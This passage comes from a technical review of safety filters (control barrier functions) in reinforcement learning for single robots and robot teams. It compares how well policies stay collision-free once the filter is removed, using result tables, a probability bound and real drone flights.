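Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the executed one, and a is the gradient of h, which points in the direction that increases the safety margin fastest. The constant α sets how fast the margin may shrink, and w is the weight of the term. The first part of the term measures how far the proposal breaks the safety condition. The second part adds a penalty of at most 1 for the correction, and σ sets how quickly this penalty grows with the size of the correction.

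For the drone 2 metres from the wall, h is 2 and α is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.98w for proposing to approach at 2 metres per second and 0.14w for proposing 1.1 metres per second.

The first test of the method used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The weight w was 100, while progress towards the goal earned at most 20 per step, so pushing against the filter was rarely worthwhile. The table shows how many of 1,000 random tests each policy completed.

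| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter was almost perfect with the filter on, but without it did worse than the policy trained with no protection. This confirms the earlier finding that training with a filter alone can leave a policy dependent on it. The drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed the same effect with small penalties.

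This result is more encouraging about penalties than the Snake result. A large, graded penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter, although the failure rate was still about 7 per cent without the filter, compared with 1 per cent with it. The tasks are also very different, because the robot's distance to an obstacle directly indicates how dangerous a velocity is, while the danger of a corridor in Snake depends on what both snakes do over many steps.

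Most of the improvement came from the safety reward. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without a filter by less than 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference was larger when training included random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7 per cent with both and 87.6 per cent with the reward alone. The filter's main benefits were preventing violations during training and making learning faster.

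*CBF-RL* also tested the combined method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policies trained in simulation and then ran on the robot without a filter or further training. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs without using a camera. For the stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the next riser, so training penalized steps that would have caught the robot's toe.

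On stairs with 30-centimetre risers, a policy trained without the filter or the safety reward caught its feet and stumbled, while the *CBF-RL* policy climbed up and down. This shows that a policy can keep what it learned from a filter when it runs on real hardware. The paper gives no success rates for the robot. It also did not test policies trained with only the filter or only the reward, so the robot results do not show which of the two was responsible.

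### Replacing the shield or keeping it

A recent alternative is to have the policy learn a substitute for the shield. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) do this for masks in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They train the agent with the true mask and also teach its network to predict which actions are valid, so that the predicted mask can replace the true one after training.

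They also explain why training without a mask often goes wrong. When an agent learns that an action is invalid in the states it visits, the update changes parameters that the network also uses for other states, which can make the action less likely where it would be valid and useful. They prove that, under certain conditions, the action's probability in an unvisited state where it is valid falls exponentially with the number of updates. An intervention penalty might similarly teach a policy to avoid an action everywhere because it was unsafe in a few states.

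In experiments on three complex games, Zabounidis and colleagues found that agents could use predicted masks with little loss in performance. But they note that these agents only matched agents trained without masks, because a predicted mask sometimes differs from the one used in training. Such an error wastes a move in a game, but in a safety filter it could let through an action that causes a crash, so a predicted mask does not give the guarantee of a real shield. Before removing the true mask, though, engineers can compare the predictions with it.

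Other recent work avoids the problem by keeping the filter. Wu and colleagues call using the same filter in training and deployment critical to their method, since their robots learn to work with it. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps its filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, so that safety does not compete with the task in the policy's objective. Oh and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the filter stays on. Poor results without the filter would not be a flaw in these methods, provided that the filter never fails or gets switched off.

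### The limits of single-agent tests

Removing the shield from a single agent leaves the rules of the rest of its environment unchanged, but when a whole team loses its shields, each agent also faces teammates that behave differently than they did in training. A policy might be safe when only its own shield is removed but fail when all the shields are off. A test for teams therefore has to include runs with some of the shields removed and runs with all of them removed. The Snake experiment does not test this, because the opponent was not learning and did not lose a shield.

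Single-agent tests also cannot show whether a penalty went to the right agent. In the doorway example, if only robot B is penalized, the two robots pass a test without the shield even though A never learns to wait.

Small failure rates also add up in a group. A team of three has 3 pairs of robots that could collide, while a team of 16 has 120. If each pair independently had a 1 per cent chance of colliding in an episode, the team of three would have a collision in about 3 per cent of episodes and the team of 16 in about 70 per cent.

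Fading out shields becomes riskier for the same reason. If ten robots each have a shield that is active with probability 0.95 at every step, independently of the others, all ten shields are active in only about 60 per cent of steps. A single random draw for the whole team would keep all the shields on in 95 per cent of steps, but would leave every robot unprotected at once in the other 5 per cent.

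## Experiments with robot teams that lose their filter

In 2026, Gadipudi and colleagues trained robot teams with one central filter, then removed it for the whole team at once and counted the collisions.

### Why a team might drop its filter

A central filter must collect every robot's state and proposed action, then solve one optimization problem for the whole team. Each pair of robots adds a constraint, so a team of 3 has 3 constraints and a team of 20 has 190. Gadipudi and colleagues timed the filter on one processor thread and measured 0.3 milliseconds per step for 3 robots and 16.9 milliseconds for 20. Their trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot at every team size, and each robot can run its own copy.

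The optimization is fast enough to keep the filter running with 20 robots. It takes 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the 50 milliseconds between actions. Communication may be the bigger obstacle, because that time does not include gathering the robots' states and proposed actions.

Computing time also depends on the kind of filter. The central filter that Xu and colleagues built for connected cars exceeded its 100-millisecond limit with 20 or more cars. In their decentralized version, each car solves its own small problem, which took an average of 3.3 milliseconds with 2 cars and 8.0 with 50. This version also prevented every collision, and the cars' average speed was at most 5 per cent lower. However, every car must broadcast its state and route without delay.

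A team with a reliable radio link could therefore keep its filters. Removing them makes more sense when robots cannot communicate reliably or do not know their own state accurately. *CBF-RL* gives inaccurate state estimates as a reason for letting robots fly or walk without a filter, since noise in a real robot's estimates makes a filter hard to use.

### How the team learns

The simulated robots are discs with a radius of 15 centimetres in an arena 10 metres wide, with two or four round obstacles that change every episode. In training, they start evenly spaced on a circle and must reach the opposite side, so all their paths cross among the obstacles in the middle. Gadipudi and colleagues trained one version in which the robots set their velocity directly, and a harder one in which they set their acceleration and so need time to brake.

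The method has three parts, which run together during training.

1. A central filter corrects the team's joint proposal at every step. With velocity control, this provably prevents all collisions. With acceleration control, a robot may coast towards an obstacle too fast to meet the filter's condition, so the filter can relax a constraint at a cost. There is no proof for this case, but no training run recorded a collision.
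2. The critics and the policy learn from the executed actions through implicit Q-learning.
3. The policy imitates the filter in situations that the program invents, because the filter keeps the real training data almost free of near-collisions.

For the third part, the program builds 256 situations at each update. In about 40 per cent of them, robots are within 60 centimetres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. Another 30 per cent come from the recorded data, and the rest are recorded situations with random changes to the robots' positions and velocities. In each situation, a simple controller proposes flying towards the goal and curving around anything in the way. The central filter corrects this proposal, and the policy learns to output the corrected action. No robot has to enter a dangerous situation, because the filter can calculate a correction for any state.

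*GCBF+* (2024) had already trained controllers for robot teams to stay close to the output of a filter based on a learned barrier function. Gadipudi and colleagues combine this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning so that the policy can improve on the simple controller it copies.

After training, each robot acts on what it can sense within 2.5 metres, or 3 metres with acceleration control. Its network condenses information about any number of neighbors into a fixed-size summary, so the same policy can run in a larger team. Because no robot can fully predict the joint filter's corrections, training also penalizes each robot for exceeding its own share of the limit on a pair's approach speed.

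### Which part prevents the collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in their hardest setting, which had three robots, four obstacles and acceleration control. They then ran the same policies in teams of 16 without retraining. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision and the share of robots that reached their goals, both measured without the filter. Each figure covers three training runs with 100 episodes each.

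| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and imitation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and imitation (full method) | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Imitation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

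The first two rows fit the two causes of failure seen in single agents. SAC learned from proposed actions with no penalty for overrides, which exposed it to action aliasing, and it collided almost every time. Implicit Q-learning used the executed actions and collided far less often. The 8 per cent of collisions that remained were plausibly due to missing experience, because imitation in near-collision states eliminated them.

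The third row complicates this account because SAC still learned from proposed actions, yet with imitation it had no collisions in the training setting. The filter's corrected actions give the policy a direct target, which can outweigh a misleading critic. Imitation therefore seems to address both causes, and implicit Q-learning matters much less once the policy imitates the filter.

With 16 robots, the collision rate was 13.0 per cent for SAC and 7.0 per cent for implicit Q-learning. This is weak evidence that the algorithms differ, because a minor setting can have a larger effect. When Gadipudi and colleagues reduced the sensing radius in training from 3 to 2.5 metres, the full method's collision rate rose to 15.7 per cent.

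They attribute the collisions in every episode with 16 robots to the lack of crowded near-collisions in the recorded data. The number of robots must also have contributed, because a larger team has more pairs that can collide. If implicit Q-learning's 8 per cent collision rate came only from collisions between robots, 16 robots with the same independent risk per pair would collide in about 96 per cent of episodes.

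The reward makes the policy more effective but can make it less safe in a larger team. Imitation alone led to the fewest collisions with 16 robots, but about 7 per cent of the robots never reached their goals. The balance depends on the weight of the imitation loss. With weights of 10, 50 and 100, teams of 16 robots trained with the full method had collisions in 36.0, 7.0 and 1.3 per cent of episodes, and nearly all robots reached their goals. None of these weights led to a collision in the training setting, so a test with only three robots would have missed a large difference in safety.

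### What the robots observe, and how many there are

Across both kinds of control and three training settings, the full method with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, 93 to 95 per cent of the robots reached their goals, close to the filter's own 95 per cent. Policies that observed the whole scene reached more goals there but collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes, because they passed too close to obstacles in narrow gaps.

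Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two kinds of policy they compared also used different networks. When they gave the network designed for local sensing an unlimited sensing radius, it had no collisions in the same setting with acceleration control. The way the network represents nearby objects may therefore matter more than its sensing radius.

The three-robot policies had no collisions in teams of up to eight robots. With random starts and goals, they collided in less than 1 per cent of episodes with up to 16 robots and in 3.3 per cent with 20. On the circle, collisions began in teams of more than 12, and most were with obstacles. The central filter thus requires the most computation in the large teams that are least safe without it.

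### *CBF-RL* with several robots

*CBF-RL* had worked well for a single robot, so Gadipudi and colleagues adapted it to teams as their main comparison. They kept the same filter and networks, trained with SAC, and penalized both robots in a pair when their proposed actions broke the pair's limit. The table compares the two methods with local sensing and no filter.

| Robots and obstacles | Control | Collisions, full method | Collisions, *CBF-RL* | Goals, full method | Goals, *CBF-RL* |
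|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Velocity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 and 4 | Acceleration | 0.0% | 2.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 3 and 2 | Velocity | 0.0% | 5.7% | 100% | 37.7% |
| 3 and 2 | Acceleration | 0.0% | 22.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 3 and 4 | Velocity | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 and 4 | Acceleration | 0.0% | 44.0% | 93.4% | 11.4% |

With one robot, *CBF-RL* performed nearly as well as the full method. With three robots and acceleration control, the robots collided in 23 to 67 per cent of episodes, a range including the results for policies that observed the whole scene.

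Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the barrier reward penalizes a robot for approaching any limit too fast, and that every route through a crowded crossing approaches a limit. The robots can avoid the penalty by not crossing. Turning the filter back on did not help in the tests with four obstacles, where at most 13 per cent of the robots reached their goals, so the policies themselves had become too cautious.

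This explanation does not cover the case with two obstacles and acceleration control, where almost all the robots reached their goals but the team still collided in more than a fifth of episodes. These robots were not too timid, and the reward had apparently failed to make their proposed actions safe.

In the hardest setting, the reward cut the share of episodes in which robots trained with SAC collided from 98.3 to 44.0 per cent. But the share of robots reaching their goals also fell, from 100 to 11.4 per cent, so the team gained some safety by largely giving up the task.

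The comparison may also understate what *CBF-RL* can do. Gadipudi and colleagues tried only three weights for the reward, with one training run each. The largest weight had the fewest collisions with both kinds of control, so a wider search might find a better setting, although a larger weight could make the robots even more timid. The original method also used PPO rather than SAC.

Penalties do not always fail in teams. The connected cars of Xu and colleagues became much safer without slowing down, though they could already drive when fine-tuning with the intervention penalty began. The robots in the *CBF-RL* comparison had to learn the task and the safety rule together, which may have made them more likely to end up not moving.

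### From imitation loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that, for their own method, imitating the filter well limits how unsafe the policy can be once the filter is removed. The proof links the imitation loss, the policy's distance from the filter's action, the amount by which the policy breaks the filter's condition, and the safety margin.

Let e be the distance between the team's joint action and the filter's corrected action in some state. The imitation loss is the average squared distance per robot on a normalized scale, so a small loss means that e is usually small. With velocity control, let ν be the speed at which the policy reduces a margin h beyond what the filter would allow. Then

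ν ≤ k e

where k is 1 for an obstacle or wall and √2 for a pair of robots. A policy close to the filter's action can therefore break the filter's condition only slightly.

The next step describes how the margin changes over time. If Δt is the length of a step and α the filter's constant, then

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₜ − Δt νₜ

The experiments use α = 3 per second and Δt = 0.05 seconds, so αΔt is 0.15. When h is negative, the first term brings it 15 per cent closer to zero at each step, which keeps small errors from adding up without limit. If ν never exceeds v, a robot that starts safely always keeps h at or above −v/α.

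For an obstacle, h includes a buffer of 7.5 centimetres, so a collision requires h to fall below −0.075 metres. If the policy never exceeds the allowed speed by more than 0.15 metres per second, h cannot fall below −0.05 metres, and the robot uses at most two thirds of the buffer. The robot will not hit the obstacle as long as the excess stays below 0.225 metres per second.

A learned policy may occasionally make a larger error, so the final step bounds a probability. With a buffer of ρ, the probability of a particular collision at any one step is at most

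C E[ν²] / (αρ)²

E[ν²] is the average of ν² over the states used for imitation. The constant C measures how much more often any region of states occurs in deployment than in the imitation data. The coverage assumption is that C is finite. If the team reaches situations that the imitation data never includes, this assumption fails and the bound does not apply. The bound for a whole episode is the original bound times the number of steps.

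The bound is too loose to certify the policies in the experiments. For five robots and four obstacles with velocity control and local sensing, the typical excess on the imitation states was 0.05 metres per second. Even with C = 1, the smallest value the assumption allows, the bound is about 5 per cent per step for an obstacle. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, so the bound for an episode is far above 100 per cent, but the team collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes. If the bound is calculated from the imitation loss instead of the measured excess, it is above 100 per cent for a single step.

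The loss is more useful for ranking policies. Gadipudi and colleagues checked the chain on 75 trained policies, including some trained with SAC and *CBF-RL*. All the inequalities they tested held, as expected if the code correctly implements the theory. Across the 21 policies with velocity control, the rank correlation between imitation loss and collision rate was 0.86. An engineer could therefore use the loss to discard poor policies before testing them without a filter.

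With acceleration control, the first inequality still holds if it allows for violations by the filter itself, but the bound on the margin gains a term that depends on the length of a time step. In a simulated worst case, a robot passing an obstacle sideways lost 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre buffer in this way. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on measurements alone to assess safety under acceleration control, which they used in the ablation, the tests with up to 20 robots and all the flights with real drones.

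*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for barrier-based rewards, which may improve a robot's observed behavior without providing a formal safety certificate for its policy.

### Flights with real quadrotors

Gadipudi and colleagues flew their three-robot policies on Crazyflie quadrotors without a filter or further training. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The table gives the smallest distance between the centres of two drones. Their propellers touch when the centres are 13 centimetres apart.

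| What the drones observe | Obstacles | Drones | Flights | Flights with contact | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby objects | 4, scattered | 3 | 6 | 0 | 25 cm |
| Nearby objects | 4, in a spread-out row | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 cm |
| Nearby objects | 4, in a tight row | 3 | 1 | 1 | Contact |
| Nearby objects | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 cm |
| Whole scene | 2 or 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 26 cm |
| Whole scene | 2, virtual | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18 cm |

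The contact happened when two drones met in the central gap of the tight row, a situation similar to the doorway example. The policy's commands brought them closer until they touched. The drones followed those commands accurately, so the fault lay with the policy.

One contact in 18 flights is compatible with a true contact rate from well under 1 per cent to about 27 per cent. The result for five drones comes from only two flights. Gadipudi and colleagues did not fly any of the competing methods, so these tests show that the policy can work on real drones but not that it works better there than the alternatives.

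The conditions were easier than a team flying independently outdoors would face. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and a laptop calculated what each one would have sensed and ran its policy. "Local sensing" therefore describes the information the policy received, and the flights did not test onboard sensors. All the drones flew at a fixed height of 80 centimetres. The researchers also scaled down the arena and slowed the motion, which limited the drones to about 0.4 metres per second in each direction.

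### Teams that use a filter only as a reward

In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew up to six Crazyflie drones that did all their sensing and computing on board. Each drone had a 168-megahertz processor with 192 kilobytes of working memory. It measured distances to obstacles with coarse sensors and received its neighbors' positions and velocities by radio. A standard filter would also have needed the obstacles' exact positions and shapes, which the drones did not have.

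Their filter never corrected an action, even during training. Later in training, a simulator calculated what the filter would have done and penalized the policy for disagreeing with it or coming close to a safety limit. The simulated drones carried out their own proposals and sometimes collided, so the training data included the consequences of unsafe actions. This avoids both action aliasing and the lack of near-collisions, but would be unacceptable for training on real drones.

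Chiu and colleagues had eight simulated drones swap sides, and counted a trial as a success if all eight reached their goals without a collision. They report that removing the barrier reward reduced the success rate from 48 to 14 per cent. But the effect depended on whether the critic had a memory of earlier steps, as the table shows (50 trials per setting).

| Critic | Straight flight, with barrier reward | Straight flight, without | Swapping sides, with barrier reward | Swapping sides, without |
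|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 88% | 33% | 48% | 14% |
| Without memory | 76% | 76% | 34% | 30% |

The barrier reward made almost no difference when the critic had no memory, so it may mainly have helped with a problem that the critic with memory had in learning the task. Chiu and colleagues instead treat the drop from 48 to 14 per cent as evidence of how important the reward is.

The timing of the reward also mattered. Applying it from the start reduced success to 37 per cent in straight flight and 31 per cent when swapping sides, mostly because some drones failed to reach their goals. This fits the idea that the *CBF-RL* teams became too cautious because they had to learn safety before they had mastered the task.

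The policy also became less reliable in larger teams. With 24 simulated drones, the whole team succeeded in only 16 per cent of straight flights and 6 per cent of swaps. Chiu and colleagues report that real drones flew at up to 2 metres per second with almost no collisions, in an indoor warehouse and outdoors. These flights test sensing more realistically than those of Gadipudi and colleagues, but the safety of the two sets of flights is hard to compare without exact collision counts.

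*Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) also replaces the filter with a barrier-based reward, in simulations of connected cars at an intersection. Learning was more stable with this reward than with penalties based on distance or time to collision.

### A team that keeps its filter

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compared a policy trained with a safety filter to one trained without it, flying three Crazyflie drones with the filter on in both cases. The drones trained with the filter passed through two shared waypoints and reached their landing spots in 12.95 seconds. Those trained without it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing, and it had to make a second attempt. Each policy appears to have been flown only once, but the result suggests that training with a filter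 can help even when the filter stays on.

Keeping the filter did not guarantee safety for the whole team either. Filters that consider one pair at a time can require conflicting actions from a robot with two close neighbors. In a simulation of three aircraft, each pair could initially have avoided a collision if the third aircraft had been absent, but the aircraft still came closer together than the safety limit allowed. The method therefore penalizes a robot during training for having more than one close neighbor, so that the policy learns to avoid situations its filter may be unable to resolve.
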